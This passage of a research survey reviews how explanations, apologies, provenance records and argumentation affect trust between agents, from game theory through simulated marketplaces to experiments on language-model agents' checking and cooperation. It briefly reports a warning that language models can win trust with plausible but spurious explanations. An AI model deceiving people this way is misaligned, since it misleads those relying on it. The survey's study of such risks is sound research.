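An agent that hopes for future work has more to lose from lying. But long-term partners often see different things, so even honest partners can come into conflict. In *Private Observation, Communication and Collusion*, Matsushima and Kandori (1998) consider firms that have agreed to keep prices high. Each firm sees its own sales but not its rivals' secret discounts, and sales also vary by chance, so a firm with poor sales may suspect cheating while the others notice nothing wrong. Matsushima and Kandori construct equilibria in which the firms voluntarily tell each other what they have observed, and use them to prove folk theorems. A folk theorem shows, roughly, that patient players can sustain any outcome that is better for all of them than the punishment for breaking the arrangement.

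Compte (1998), in *Communication in Repeated Games with Imperfect Private Monitoring*, points out that players may have reason to withhold what they saw, because reporting bad news may set off a punishment that hurts the reporter too. With three or more players, the group may be able to detect a cheat without hearing from everyone, and Compte proves a version of the folk theorem for that case. There is no equivalent theorem for two players, though they can almost always come close to the efficient outcome. Players can also make cheating easier to deter by delaying their reports.

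Comparing messages is another way to keep them truthful. *Communication and cooperation in repeated games* (2019) constructs equilibria in which players cross-check each other's reports, so that even cheap talk helps them monitor one another. The delivery agent's client could likewise put the same questions to the subcontractor and to the customers whose parcels came late. However, Sugaya (2011) proves in *Folk Theorem in Repeated Games with Private Monitoring* that a folk theorem generally holds without any communication, provided that each player can receive a large enough variety of signals about the others.

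In the two 1998 papers, players report what they saw, not why they acted as they did, so these theorems support explanations only indirectly. The difference matters in a Prisoner's Dilemma with action noise. Suppose the game flips 5% of moves, and after 20 rounds a player says that all four of its defections were accidents. A player that always meant to cooperate would have four or more accidents only about one time in 60, so its partner should be suspicious. But the partner could work that out just by counting defections. The excuse would add something only if the player said which defections were accidents and the partner could check, for example against the game's own log.

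### Apologies that cost something

An apology need not name a cause, so its credibility has to come from something else. *From Apology to Action* (Ufeoshi, Di Stefano and colleagues, 2026) draws on several lines of theory, including the economist Benjamin Ho's model of apologies as signals in a trust game. It also draws on evolutionary models by its co-author The Anh Han and various colleagues, in which strategies with higher payoffs become more common in a population. Han and colleagues found that apology and forgiveness can keep an agreement going after a mistake, but only if apologising lowers the apologiser's payoff enough.

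The Prisoner's Dilemma payoffs given earlier show why it matters how many points a player must give up to apologise. Suppose one player has just defected. Its partner will cooperate again until the next defection if it apologises, and otherwise will defect in every remaining round. An exploiter would apologise, defect once more for 5 points instead of 1, and then lose the partner's cooperation for good, so forgiveness is worth 4 points to it. A player that defected by accident and wants to cooperate would gain 2 points in every remaining round, or 20 points over ten rounds. With ten rounds left, if apologising means giving up between 4 and 20 points, only the cooperator would gain by it. With just two rounds left, forgiveness is worth 4 points to both, so no such requirement would lead the cooperator to apologise and the exploiter not to.

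A costly apology that pays the injured partner can also work simply as compensation. If the apologiser cheated again, the partner would get 0 points instead of 1. A payment of 5 more than covers that loss, so the partner could accept the apology and cooperate while still expecting the apologiser to cheat. To find out whether the apology changed the partner's belief, an experimenter would have to destroy the payment instead of handing it over. Ufeoshi and colleagues cite work by Ohtsubo and Watanabe in which people judged costlier apologies to be more sincere, but those ratings measure a belief, not a decision to trust.

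### When honest partners cannot explain

The obstacle discussed so far is the motive to lie. *Why Trust in AI May Be Inevitable* (Truong, Puranam and Tsetlin, 2025) argues that explanation can fail even between parties that are honest, willing and able to communicate perfectly, and that trust must then take the place of explanation.

One model represents an explainer's knowledge as a network of concepts. To explain something new, the explainer has to find a concept that the listener already has and build a path from it. In one example, an engineer has to explain a diagnostic system to a doctor. The system combines many decision trees, so the engineer could compare it to asking for second opinions. An engineer who starts with the mathematics of training may run out of time before thinking of this comparison.

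In the model, the explainer tries one concept at a time. Each attempt carries a penalty, and both parties benefit as soon as an attempt succeeds. If the explainer's network has N concepts, including the one to be explained, and the listener shares K of them, success takes N/(K + 1) attempts on average. With 100 concepts, the average is 50 attempts if they share one and 10 if they share nine.

The parties don't know how much they share, so they must decide when to give up. If every amount of overlap seems equally likely, the first attempt has a 1/2 chance of success, the next has 1/3 and the one after that 1/4. The beta formula gives the same figures for a record with no successes. Suppose success is worth 10 points and each attempt uses up 3 points. The attempts are worth 5, 3.33 and 2.50 points on average, so the parties should stop after two failures, which will happen one time in three.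 If there were 100 concepts to try, stopping would still be right, even though in about 97% of those cases the parties do share a concept and would find it by carrying on.

The argument is sound for that case, but Truong and colleagues' stopping rule compares only the next attempt's expected benefit with its cost, which can mislead parties that are confident of some overlap. Suppose they know that exactly one concept in ten will work, and that finding it is worth 10. The first attempt is worth 1 on average, so if each attempt costs 1.5, parties following the rule would not begin. Yet a full search would take 5.5 attempts on average, costing 8.25 for a certain gain of 10. Truong and colleagues do find that confidence can make the expected benefit rise at first, and that confident parties should persist for longer.

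In the model, the listener also doesn't tell the explainer where to start, but a doctor could tell the engineer which concepts were familiar. Software agents that share a format for describing their states, as Beaumont, Yan and Collier propose, would know in advance which concepts they had in common. How hard the search is also depends on what needs explaining. Any client in the delivery business understands "my subcontractor lost the parcel", whereas the reasons for a large neural network's choice may take many steps to connect to anything the client knows.

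The step from failed explanation to trust is the weakest part of Truong and colleagues' argument. A client that cannot understand an agent may refuse to hire it, check its work or demand a guarantee. Truong and colleagues recommend independent verification and track records, which are also evidence. Their argument therefore shows that if a client is to rely on an agent at all, it must sometimes do so for reasons other than an explanation. They regard this as second best, because a listener who accepts a result without understanding it cannot adapt it to new cases. They also warn that language models can win trust with plausible but spurious explanations.

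Bayes' rule shows another way in which some trust must come first. The excuse in the opening example triples the odds that the agent is reliable. It can persuade a client that starts with a probability above 0.5, but it raises a client that starts at 0.2 only to 0.43. Uncheckable explanations are therefore least useful to the agents with the worst reputations, which have the most to explain. A log thirty times more likely to come from a reliable agent than from an unreliable one would raise the same client from 0.2 to 0.88.

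### What theory predicts

If an agent gets paid whether or not it performs, and can lie freely, its excuses should not change a careful client's decision. Explanations should help where the agent would also suffer from a bad match, where the client can check the claim, or where the agent would lose something by lying. *Strategic Communication with Lying Costs* divides most earlier theory between models in which senders cannot lie and models of cheap talk, but many real cases fall between the two. Suppose a false excuse wins a job worth 2 to the agent, and clients catch one lie in ten. A fine of more than 20 would make lying unprofitable. A smaller fine might be enough if some agents value the job less, because it doesn't have to deter every liar. In the opening example, it only has to keep the share of unreliable agents that offer the excuse below 45%.

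These predictions assume that agents lie whenever lying benefits them and that clients take this into account. People in laboratory games, and simulated agents that learn from experience, may do neither. To test whether clients respond correctly, an experimenter therefore has to record how often reliable and unreliable agents offer each explanation. If both kinds offer an excuse equally often, it carries no information about reliability, and clients who hire more often after hearing it are making a mistake.

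## Simulated marketplaces where agents report circumstances

In a simulated marketplace, the researcher decides which providers are reliable and what goes wrong on each job, and so always knows whether an excuse is true. The researcher can then measure how much better clients do when they take excuses into account. But the researcher also writes the rule that clients follow when they learn of an excuse, so these experiments can show how much explanations would help clients that used them in a particular way, but not whether clients with a choice would use them at all.

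### Finding excuses in the records

In *An integrated trust and reputation model for open multi-agent systems*, Huynh, Jennings and Shadbolt (2006) observed that eBay's reputation scores contained so little information that users also had to read the written comments. Miles and Griffiths gave their simulated clients provenance records that software could search, written in PROV, a standard format from the World Wide Web Consortium. A PROV record is a graph that links activities to the things they used or produced and to the agents responsible. It can also hold times and attributes, such as the resolution of an image.

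In this system, a program called an assessor infers the explanation for a provider's behaviour from past records, so the provider does not supply one. A client that needs a service asks the assessor, which gathers the records of the client and its acquaintances and searches them for patterns that suggest an excuse. The assessor then gives less weight to the ratings that match those patterns and recommends a provider.

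Miles and Griffiths defined three patterns, one of which covers a replaced subcontractor. The assessor first looks for a job in which the provider gave part of the client's request to a subcontractor and used the result in its own work. It then needs a sign that the subcontractor was to blame. One sign is a defect in both results, as when a website looks poor because the subcontractor's images had a low resolution. Another is that the job took longer than a reasonable limit and the subcontractor alone used a significant part of that limit. Finally, the provider must have stopped using the subcontractor. In the experiment, the assessor learned this from the provider's current advertisement.

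A freak event, such as a flood or volcanic ash, is recorded as an agent responsible for one stage of the job. The event is the likely cause if a parcel was in good condition before that stage and damaged after it, or if most of the delay happened during that stage.

The pattern for a poor organisation is looser. It matches whenever a provider did poor work while acting for an organisation it has since left, whether or not the organisation caused the poor work.

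The patterns for subcontractors and organisations also have a version for good results, so a provider loses credit for successes it owed to a good subcontractor or employer it no longer has.

### From a match to a discount

Miles and Griffiths built these patterns into FIRE, an existing reputation model. *FIRE* (Huynh, Jennings and Shadbolt, 2004) combines four sources of trust: a client's own experience, reports from other clients, rules about relationships such as common ownership, and references that a provider collects from past customers. In their simulations, clients using FIRE gained about 40% more than clients using SPORAS, an older model, so FIRE is a respectable baseline. Miles and Griffiths kept only the client's own experience and other clients' reports, and weighted them equally.

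Every rating in FIRE is between −1 and +1, and trust is their weighted average:

trust = Σ (weight × rating) / Σ weight.

FIRE weights each rating by its age. In Miles and Griffiths's experiment, the weight halved every five rounds. Their own method instead weights ratings by circumstances, so a rating from a job affected by a freak event has a weight of only 25%.

Suppose the delivery agent was rated +0.8 ten rounds ago, +0.8 five rounds ago and −0.6 just now, when a flood delayed the shipment. FIRE weights these ratings by age, at 0.25, 0.5 and 1, which gives a trust value of 0. A client that ignores age but gives less weight to the rating from the flood might use weights of 1, 1 and 0.25, which gives 0.64. A client that multiplied the two sets of weights would get 0.45.

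Miles and Griffiths say that the weight should reflect how convincing an agent finds the excuse, but for simplicity they gave every client the same weight for each pattern. The program therefore uses a value set in advance for how far an explanation moves the trusting agent, which is what an experiment on explanation would be meant to measure.

### What the discounts were worth

The market consisted of 100 agents that bought services from each other over 1,000 rounds. Each could provide three of five types of service and had a 50% chance of needing one in any round. It chose the provider it trusted most 80% of the time and otherwise moved down its ranking. Agents changed subcontractors and organisations every 1 to 15 rounds. Freak events occurred with a probability of 25%, and three of the ten organisations had a poor culture that made their members' work worse. The client's gain from a job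 was the average of its quality and timeliness. Miles and Griffiths ran each method on 50 networks and compared the average total gain with that of ordinary FIRE:

| Circumstances in the market | Discounting by circumstances only | Discounting by circumstances and age |
|---|---|---|
| All three | 10.1% better | 9.3% better |
| Freak events | 1.1% better | about the same gain |
| Replaced subcontractors | worse | 1.6% better |
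| Poor organisations | 13.2% better | better, but by less |

These are changes in results as well as beliefs, because a client gains only by choosing a better provider. Miles and Griffiths report no significance tests, so the smallest differences could be due to chance.

They believe the main advantage was speed. Fifteen rounds after a provider leaves a bad organisation, FIRE still gives the last rating the provider received there an eighth of the weight of a new one. A client that knows about the move can discount the old ratings at once. Clients had many chances to do this because circumstances in this market changed every few rounds, and they would have fewer in a market with more stable partnerships.

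Also discounting ratings by age made little difference when all the circumstances were present, and it reduced the gain for organisations. If the assessor has already identified the ratings that no longer apply, discounting the rest only loses useful evidence. But if it has misjudged which ratings apply, discounting limits the damage, because a wrongly trusted rating soon stops counting. This is probably why clients needed it in the market with unreliable subcontractors. Miles and Griffiths concluded that their subcontractor pattern was imprecise, but they had not found out why. Perhaps some subcontractors relied on subcontractors of their own. If a provider keeps the same subcontractor, but that subcontractor replaces a bad one of its own, the provider's old failures are out of date and the pattern does not match them.

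The organisation pattern produced the largest gain, although it does not test who was to blame. It worked because Miles and Griffiths had programmed poor cultures to lower the quality of their members' work. In a real market, a good worker who left a bad firm and a bad worker whom a good firm dismissed could have the same record of poor work followed by a departure, and an assessor using this pattern would excuse both. The gain therefore depends on how well the patterns match the real causes of failure, which a client, unlike the designer of a simulation, does not know in advance.

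In Miles and Griffiths's simulation, clients received recommendations without reasons. Miles and Griffiths planned to generate reasons from the records next. Nunes and colleagues later tested explanations of reputation scores on people.

### When providers can stay silent or lie

All of this assumes accurate records. Providers are the obvious source, but they may lose business if they record poor work. Miles and Griffiths suggest that contracts could require records, perhaps with a notary to vouch for them, and that both parties to an exchange could confirm what passed between them. Barakat, Taylor and colleagues (2021), in *A Reputation-based Framework for Honest Provenance Reporting*, instead let providers choose to report their circumstances, withhold them or lie about them, and tried to give them an incentive to be honest.

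Their clients check each report against other providers' reports. If the delivery agent reports a flood, the assessor finds the providers that reported working nearby at around the same time. The claim gets a reliability of 0.9 if at least half of these witnesses also reported the flood, and 0.1 otherwise. The assessor uses the same check for a report that nothing unusual happened. A provider that reports nothing gets 0.5.

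Providers then have two incentives to report. The weight incentive is the kind of discount that Miles and Griffiths used: a rating counts for only a tenth of its usual weight if the provider says a freak event affected the job. The discount applies even if the claim is false. The penalty for lying comes from the confidence incentive. The assessor averages the reliability of a provider's reports over all its jobs and multiplies the result by FIRE's ordinary measure of confidence, which depends on such things as the number of ratings. The score that clients use to rank providers is

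score = confidence × reputation + (1 − confidence) × default,

where the default is the reputation of an unknown provider, set at 0.5. For providers with long records, so that ordinary confidence is close to 1, the effect looks like this:

| The provider's reports | Confidence | Score if reputation is 0.9 | Score if reputation is 0.4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Witnesses confirm them | 0.9 | 0.86 | 0.41 |
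| There are none | 0.5 | 0.70 | 0.45 |
| Witnesses contradict them | 0.1 | 0.54 | 0.49 |

A competent provider does best by reporting truthfully. A weak one scores slightly higher when clients are less confident in what they know about it, because they then fall back on the default. These clients are more lenient than the buyers in the theory of disclosure, who assume the worst about a seller that stays silent. The weak provider still stays well behind its honest competitors, whatever it does.

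In each round of Barakat and colleagues' simulation, an ordinary provider told the truth, reported the opposite or said nothing, and over time it came to favour whichever had been most profitable. It earned 1 for each customer and paid 0.3 for each report, true or false, so reporting on ten jobs was worthwhile only if it brought more than three extra customers in the next round. The simulation had 50 competent providers, 50 less competent ones and 100 clients. In each round, a freak event struck one of four routes, and the providers on that route delivered worse service. Barakat and colleagues averaged the results of 100 runs of 2,000 rounds each.

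With neither incentive, competent providers learned to withhold reports, since reporting cost money and brought in no customers. With the weight incentive alone, they sometimes reported freak events but said nothing when a job had gone normally, because they had no bad rating to excuse. With both incentives, they learned to report truthfully in both situations. The same happened when clients used the beta model instead of FIRE. *Reputation-based Provider Incentivisation for Provenance Provision* (Barakat, Mahmoud and colleagues, 2016) had earlier found the same result in a smaller simulated market of 50 providers. Less competent providers learned to say nothing. Barakat and colleagues consider this acceptable, because clients seldom hire these providers and their silence keeps them from giving false testimony about others.

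### How many liars the system can stand

The witness check relies on most witnesses being honest, so Barakat and colleagues added providers that lied according to a fixed plan. The simplest were constant liars, which always reported the opposite of the truth. Honest providers kept reporting freak events until about 64% of all providers were constant liars. Honest reporting could continue among a majority of liars because these liars mainly harmed themselves.

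Suppose a competent provider is rated 0.9 on three ordinary jobs and 0.3 on a fourth during a flood. If it reports the flood, that rating gets a tenth of the normal weight and the provider's reputation is 0.88. If it says nothing, its reputation is 0.75. A provider that always lies would deny the flood and invent events on the three good jobs, so the good ratings would be discounted instead and its reputation would be only 0.44. Clients therefore rarely hire constant liars, and a provider that does no jobs cannot be a witness.

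Providers abandoned honest reports more readily when nothing had happened, and began to do so once constant liars exceeded about 20%. A provider that truthfully reports a flood gains a discount on a bad rating as well as greater confidence, while one that truthfully reports an ordinary day gains only the confidence, which false witnesses can take away.

Liars did more damage when they were more strategic. In one version, competent providers conspired to harm rivals that had suffered freak events by denying those events. They lied about the affected route and one other agreed route, and told the truth elsewhere. This kept their reputations high enough for clients to keep hiring them, so they often served as witnesses. Honest providers stopped reporting freak events once about 30% of providers were in the conspiracy. Liars that returned under a new name every 50 rounds did little more harm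 than constant liars. Those that behaved honestly for the first 1,000 rounds did slightly more.

These results apply to an unusually convenient kind of excuse. Many providers can see a flood, whereas perhaps only two firms know that a subcontractor lost a parcel. Witnesses can also confirm only that the flood happened, so a driver who overslept that day could blame the water and every witness would support the claim. Barakat and colleagues' competent providers had no reason to lie like this, because only freak events made them perform badly. The simulation therefore leaves out the case a client most needs to worry about, a competent agent with an occasional failure of its own to hide.

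The experiment also measured what providers reported, not the quality of the service clients received. More honest reporting should help clients choose, as it did in Miles and Griffiths's market, but the gain would have to outweigh the effort of collecting and comparing reports. Barakat and colleagues left the clients' share of that effort out of their model.

### Arguing over a reputation

Clients often hear about a provider from other clients, and can ask for the reasons behind their opinions. *Arguing about social evaluations* (Pinyol and Sabater-Mir, 2013) studies agents that do this. The reasons in its experiments explain why a buyer holds an opinion of a seller, not why the seller behaved as it did. The experiments are still relevant to whether an agent deciding whom to trust does better when it can examine reasons instead of receiving only a score.

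In one example from Pinyol and Sabater-Mir, an agent says that John is a very good driver because Emma said so and Emma is a good source. The listener considers Emma a very bad source, so it has reason to disregard the claim even though the speaker is honest. Some reputation systems would let the speaker attach a high reliability score to its opinion, but that score would depend on the speaker's own trust in Emma. Pinyol and Sabater-Mir argue that the listener should judge reliability for itself. They add that this makes lying harder, since a liar would have to invent reasons that fit what the listener already knows.

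Their agents argue by a fixed procedure. One agent gives its opinion of a seller and the reasons for it. The other can attack any reason that conflicts with its own view of the same aspect of that seller, but must give reasons for that view. The first can attack those reasons in turn, and so on until one agent has no reply and loses. If the first agent wins, the second adds the opinion to its evidence, but still uses its ordinary reputation model to decide how much weight to give it.

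Disagreements also vary in strength, measured in steps on a scale of very bad, bad, neutral, good and very good. In a worked example, a buyer calls a seller very good because its products are good and its deliveries very prompt. The listener has heard that the products are bad, two steps from good. After several exchanges the listener wins the argument, but its final objection has a strength of only one step. It can still accept the buyer's opinion if it tolerates a one-step disagreement, but rejects it if it insists on complete consistency.

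Agents cannot challenge a report of direct experience, such as "I bought from this seller three times and it delivered promptly each time." Pinyol and Sabater-Mir chose this rule partly to protect privacy, since challenging an experience would mean examining the details of each contract. Under this rule, agents cannot ask why a particular job went well or badly, which is the most important question in the delivery case.

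Pinyol and Sabater-Mir simulated a market with 40 sellers and 20 buyers. Some buyers cared only about quality and others only about delivery time, but at first they told each other only whether a seller was good. A new buyer that cared about quality then entered the market. It could try eight sellers itself and had to judge the other 32 from what the established buyers told it. It either used their opinions as given or argued about them first. In both cases its reputation model could learn to distrust bad sources, so arguing was compared with a system that already had some protection.

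Arguing made the new buyer's opinions significantly more accurate in most of the conditions tested. The benefit depended on how much the established buyers knew and how far their goals differed. Pinyol and Sabater-Mir varied the share of established buyers who could deal with only a fifth of the sellers and had to rely on hearsay about the rest. When 80% of buyers cared about quality, arguing reliably helped if between 40% and 80% of buyers were restricted in this way. When only 20% cared about quality, it helped if between 5% and 70% were. Arguing helped less when too many buyers lacked experience, because they had little to argue with, and when too few did, because most of their reasons were direct experiences that the new buyer could not challenge. The range was narrower when most buyers wanted the same thing because their opinions suited the new buyer well enough without argument.

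Pinyol and Sabater-Mir compared the new buyer's opinion of each unfamiliar seller with the opinion it should have held. They did not measure what it went on to buy, so this is evidence that its beliefs improved, but not that its decisions did. They also assumed that the resources used to exchange messages are small compared with the loss from a bad purchase, and say that arguing would be a poor choice for devices such as wireless sensors, where each message uses scarce energy.

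### Fitting reasons to the listener

A buyer that rejects every opinion based on different priorities may have little information left. In *Personalizing Communication about Trust*, Koster, Sabater-Mir and Schorlemmer (2012) tried to make more of those opinions usable by letting agents explain their priorities as well as their evidence. Suppose a buyer who cares most about price recommends a cheap, slow seller to another buyer who needs milk. The second buyer can ask why, learn that the first put price ahead of delivery time, and reply that milk has to arrive quickly. The first buyer can then judge the seller again by the second buyer's priorities, using the same experience of its prices and deliveries.

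The procedure tests whether the speaker can give the listener useful advice. The listener puts the speaker's evidence into its own trust model. If its answer differs from the speaker's, it asks for the speaker's priorities and tries again with those. If the answers still differ, the two models work too differently for the speaker's advice to be useful, and the listener should ask another agent. If the answers now match, the agents differ only in their priorities. Either agent may then adopt the other's priorities or try to persuade the other to change them, and the speaker may temporarily adopt the listener's priorities to make a recommendation.

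Koster and colleagues tested this in another market of 20 buyers and 40 sellers. Each buyer wanted either a bicycle or milk, and cared most about quality ("frugal"), price ("stingy") or delivery time ("impatient"). A new frugal buyer then had to judge the sellers using only what the other buyers told it. When each established buyer could deal with 20% of the sellers, the new buyer's judgements were slightly over 20% more accurate than with Pinyol and Sabater-Mir's method. When the established buyers knew much more, both methods were nearly perfect, because the new buyer could safely ignore anyone who disagreed with it. As in Pinyol and Sabater-Mir's experiments, the researchers measured how accurate the buyer's opinions were, not how good its purchases were.

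In some exchanges in this market, a frugal buyer could persuade a stingy one that quality saves money in the long run, because good products need replacing less often. A real buyer might reject this sensible argument, but the stingy buyers accepted it because Koster and colleagues had programmed that outcome.

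## How language-model agents respond to a partner's record

The clients in those simulated marketplaces followed rules that researchers had written, but language models have no such rules for responding to a partner's record. Researchers can find out only by experiment how a failure in the record affects a model's choice. To measure the effect of an explanation, they first need to know how models respond to failures that nobody explains.

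### Four measures of trust

The simplest way to measure a model's trust is to ask the model. Buyl, Fettach and colleagues (2025), in *Building and Measuring Trust Between Large Language Models*, adapted 18 questions from a psychological scale for close relationships and put them to GPT-4o, Gemini 2.0 Flash and DeepSeek-V3. One was whether the model felt secure in new situations "because you know I will never let you down". They also measured two kinds of behaviour. In investment games, which resemble the trust game, the model chose how much of a budget of $10 to $100,000 to send its partner. In persuasion tests, the partner argued against the model's usual answer to a question, such as whether the Moon has an atmosphere, and the researchers counted how often the model changed its answer.

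Before each test, the researchers tried to create trust in one of about two dozen ways, using friendly small talk, a scripted conversation or an instruction that described a long partnership. A method that raised one measure of trust often had no effect on another, or lowered it. Small talk combined with an instruction about the relationship worked best for persuasion and worst for investment. Across all the methods, correlations between the types of measure were low or strongly negative, although the results of the two persuasion tests agreed with each other, as did those of the three parts of the questionnaire.

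These are old models, and none of the partners had done anything to earn trust. A model's stated trust might match its behaviour more closely if it had a partner's record to judge. Still, a researcher who asks a model whether an explanation restored its trust can't assume that the answer predicts what the model will do. Buyl and colleagues also found that the same arguments persuaded models more often after small talk, so a friendly explanation might succeed because it is friendly.

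The fourth measure is the one Chen uses: whether an agent pays to check its partner's work.

| Measure | What the trusting agent does | What else can affect the result |
|---|---|---|
| Questionnaire | rates its partner | a habit of agreeing with whoever asks |
| Investment | hands over money that the partner may keep | generosity, or a taste for risk |
| Persuasion | changes its answer after the partner argues with it | weak opinions of its own |
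| Paid checking | pays to check the partner's work, or saves the money and relies on it | general caution |

Investment and paid checking are the only tasks that involve a trust decision, because a model loses nothing by changing its answer about the Moon. Paid checking is the closest to the delivery client's problem, since the client may hire the agent with or without an explanation, and the explanation may affect only whether the client pays for a check.

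### Checking a teammate that has failed

In Chen's game, four agents need a four-part password to escape a room. Each agent has an arithmetic puzzle whose answer is one part of the password. For the other parts, an agent can see which teammates have endorsed an answer but not the answer itself. In each round, an agent can pass, spend one of its four coins to see a teammate's puzzle and solve it, or volunteer a password. A correct password frees all the survivors, who keep their unspent coins as their score, while a wrong one kills the volunteer. If nobody volunteers, one agent dies at random.

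Three of the agents ran on the model that Chen was testing. The fourth, D, followed a script that set the games in which its answer would be wrong. The three carried a running summary from one game to the next. Some models check more than others whoever their partner is, so Chen compared each model with a memoryless copy of itself, which played every game as if it were the first. The table gives the average number of checks per game:

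| Model | Memoryless copy | D always right | D wrong in the first game only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 4.9 | 1.3 | 2.1 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 5.3 | 2.2 | 2.2 |
| GPT-5.1 | 2.8 | 0.4 | 1.2 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 2.6 | 0.6 | 2.8 |
| GPT-5.4 mini | 1.9 | 1.2 | 2.3 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 6.2 | 5.7 | 5.2 |

When D was reliable, the first four models made roughly 60 to 85% fewer checks than their memoryless copies. GPT-5.4 mini showed a smaller drop, and Gemini 2.5 Flash showed almost none. These figures count checks on every teammate, so part of the drop reflects trust in the other two copies of the same model.

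One early failure affected the models very differently. Gemini 3.1 Pro went back to checking about as much as it would with strangers, while Sonnet checked no more than it did with a flawless partner. When D was right for three games and then wrong for two, Sonnet's checks rose to 2.9 a game and Opus's to 2.5. After a single failure, GPT-5.1 directed 48% of its checks at D, compared with 7% for its memoryless copy. Opus instead spread its extra checks over the whole team, including teammates that had made no mistakes.

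The share of checks aimed at D also depended on when it failed. When D failed in the first two games, Sonnet aimed 57% of its later checks at D, compared with 24% when the failures came in the first and fifth games. For Opus, the shares were 53% and 37%. Sonnet made about 2.1 checks a game under both schedules, so adjacent failures led it to shift checks to D rather than make more checks overall.

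The contrast is probably smaller than these averages suggest, because they cover every game in which D was right. With spread failures, that includes three games when D had failed only once. Opus also aimed just 27% of its checks at D when the adjacent failures came in games four and five, less than with spread failures. But that average includes the three games before D had failed at all, and the share had reached 39% by the last three games. Chen ran each failure schedule only ten times per model, and the reliable condition five times.

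A client that used the beta formula would treat the two schedules alike, and one with a forgetting factor would trust D less after the spread failures, because one of them is more recent. Chen suggests that the models' summaries turn two failures in a row, but not two scattered ones, into a story that "D is unreliable". It can be reasonable to read a cluster as the sign of a single fault, but D's next nine answers were correct, which suggests that the fault had gone.

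Nobody told the agents that D had failed, or why. They could only infer a mistake when two teammates endorsed different answers or a volunteer died. The game therefore measures how models respond to unexplained failures, but it doesn't show whether an explanation from D would have led the agents to reduce their checks sooner.

Models that checked less tended to score higher. GPT-5.1 checked least in the games with failures and had the highest score under every schedule. Gemini 2.5 Flash checked most and had the lowest score, and 99% of its deaths came in rounds when nobody volunteered. But the six models differ in many ways besides trust, and this game penalizes delay heavily. Gemini 3.1 Pro scored almost as well as GPT-5.1 when D was always right (3.79 coins against 3.80) but fell to 1.92 when D failed in the first two games, so a model's success with a reliable partner is a poor guide to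 how it will cope with an unreliable one.

### Records that count for too much or too little

Chen's agents carried summaries, but an agent can also keep the full transcript. Liu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *The Memory Curse*, had copies of the same model play each other for up to 500 rounds in four games, including the Prisoner's Dilemma, the trust game and the public goods game. They varied how many past rounds the players could see, from none to 80. With no history, most models cooperated little. A short history usually helped, but in 18 of 28 combinations of model and game, cooperation then fell as the history grew. In the trust game, Gemma-3-12B cooperated 51% of the time when it could see two rounds and 10% when it could see 80. In the other ten combinations, cooperation stayed at 95% or higher.

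To test whether the length of the history or its content had reduced cooperation, Liu and colleagues showed the models 80 rounds but replaced 78 of them with invented rounds of mutual cooperation. Cooperation recovered substantially in all five models, so the old defections had caused the drop. This result gives a rough and generous estimate of how much an explanation might achieve by persuading a model to disregard old defections. An explanation leaves the defections in view and can at best give a reason to discount them, whereas Liu and colleagues removed them and added false evidence of good behaviour.

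Models often cooperated less when they wrote out their reasoning before deciding. In the game where the difference was largest for Llama-3.3-70B, it always cooperated when it gave only its decision, but only 7% of the time when it wrote out its reasoning first. Liu and colleagues suggest that written reasoning focuses on past defections, which makes retaliation easier to justify. If so, an explanation of an old defection could do harm just by mentioning it. The models tested were all open-weight and several were small, and the strongest current models may behave differently.

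Some models have the opposite problem and neglect the record. In *Epistemic Context Learning*, Zhou, Song and colleagues (2026) gave small models five past rounds from two peers, one of which had always been right and the other always wrong. The model then saw both peers' answers and reasoning on a new question and had to answer it. After training the models on this task, Zhou and colleagues switched the peers, so that the one with the perfect record was now wrong. A model that relied on the record should have done much worse, but Qwen 2.5-3B's accuracy fell only from 86.5% to 81.1% on mathematics problems and rose slightly on coding problems.

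The model had evidently learned to judge the answers it was shown, but it could not do so reliably. When both peers were wrong, its accuracy fell to 49% in mathematics and 32% in coding, compared with 65% and 64% when Zhou and colleagues trained the same model without peers.

Their remedy is to have the model read in two steps. It first writes a profile of each peer from the record alone, then sees the new question, the answers and its own profiles. The largest models could pick out the reliable peer from a short record more than 85% of the time. Under this procedure, switching the peers cut Gemini 3 Flash's accuracy by more than 40%, which shows that it was now using the record. The peers' reasoning was about the current question, not their past mistakes. Even so, an explanation of past behaviour is also fluent text that the model reads as it decides, and a small model may give it more attention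 than the record it is supposed to explain.

### From evidence to a good choice

Chen could count checks but could not say what number would have been right. Chu and Huang designed their 324 scenarios so that they could calculate this. In one of them, an agent has to get three jobs done, of types X, Y and X in that order. For each type, its partner has a 70% chance of being good and is otherwise weak. A good partner succeeds 90% of the time and a weak one 30%. The agent can delegate each job for free or pay for a backup, which guarantees the result, but the agent then learns nothing about the partner. After the first job, a software change has a 40% chance of resetting the partner's ability at X, which is then equally likely to be good or weak.

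If the partner succeeds at the first job, the chance that it is good at X rises from 0.70 to 0.875, then falls to 0.725 because of the software change. Its chance of succeeding at the last job is then 0.735. Failure there costs 12, so delegating has an expected cost of 3.18, which is less than the 3.50 for a backup. If the partner fails at the first job, its chance of succeeding at the last one is only 0.51, delegating has an expected cost of 5.88, and the agent should pay for the backup. The result of the Y job should not affect this choice, because the partner's ability at Y is independent of its ability at X. Since the software change may have changed the partner's ability at X, the first result is weaker evidence about the last job, whether it was a success or a failure.

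Each scenario has three decisions. GPT-5.6 Sol got all three right in 96.9% of the scenarios, so a language model can make this kind of judgement well. The other six models ranged from 56.5% for Qwen3.8 27B to 81.5% for Gemini 3.8 Flash. Chu and Huang also built 36 pairs of cases that differed in the partner's history or in the rules behind it. Claude Sonnet 5 correctly changed or kept its choice between the two cases in all 36 pairs, but in five pairs at least one of its choices was not the best available.

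The models made many of their mistakes when deciding whether to buy information. In 32 scenarios, including the 17 with useless tests mentioned earlier, neither of the two tests on offer was worth its price. Sol bought none of these tests, but the other six models bought 108 in total. Of those purchases, 61 could not have improved any later choice. The rest could have, but not by enough to justify the price. In one scenario, every model except Sol bought a test that cost 0.30 and reduced later losses by an average of 0.046. Some models also skipped tests that were worth buying. Claude Haiku 4.5, for example, skipped 8 of the 42.

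An agent can also learn about a partner by working with it. In 15 scenarios, the best first choice cost slightly more than the alternative but revealed more. For example, an agent could reserve the routes suggested by two advisers for an expected cost of 1.837, or follow one adviser for 1.860. Reserving both would show only that at least one route had worked, while following one would show whether that adviser was any good. Over all three decisions, following one adviser first cost 8.68 on average, compared with 9.28 for starting with both. Sonnet chose the option with the lower immediate cost in 14 of the 15 scenarios, and Haiku chose it in all of them.

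For seven of these, Chu and Huang had a matching version in which the agent could buy the same kind of information as an audit. Sonnet bought the audit in all seven, but it made the wrong first choice in all seven when it could learn only by doing the work. It seems to value information much more when it is labelled as information. Explanations come with such a label, so a model like this might give an explanation more attention than equally useful evidence from its ordinary work.

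### Supplying the probabilities

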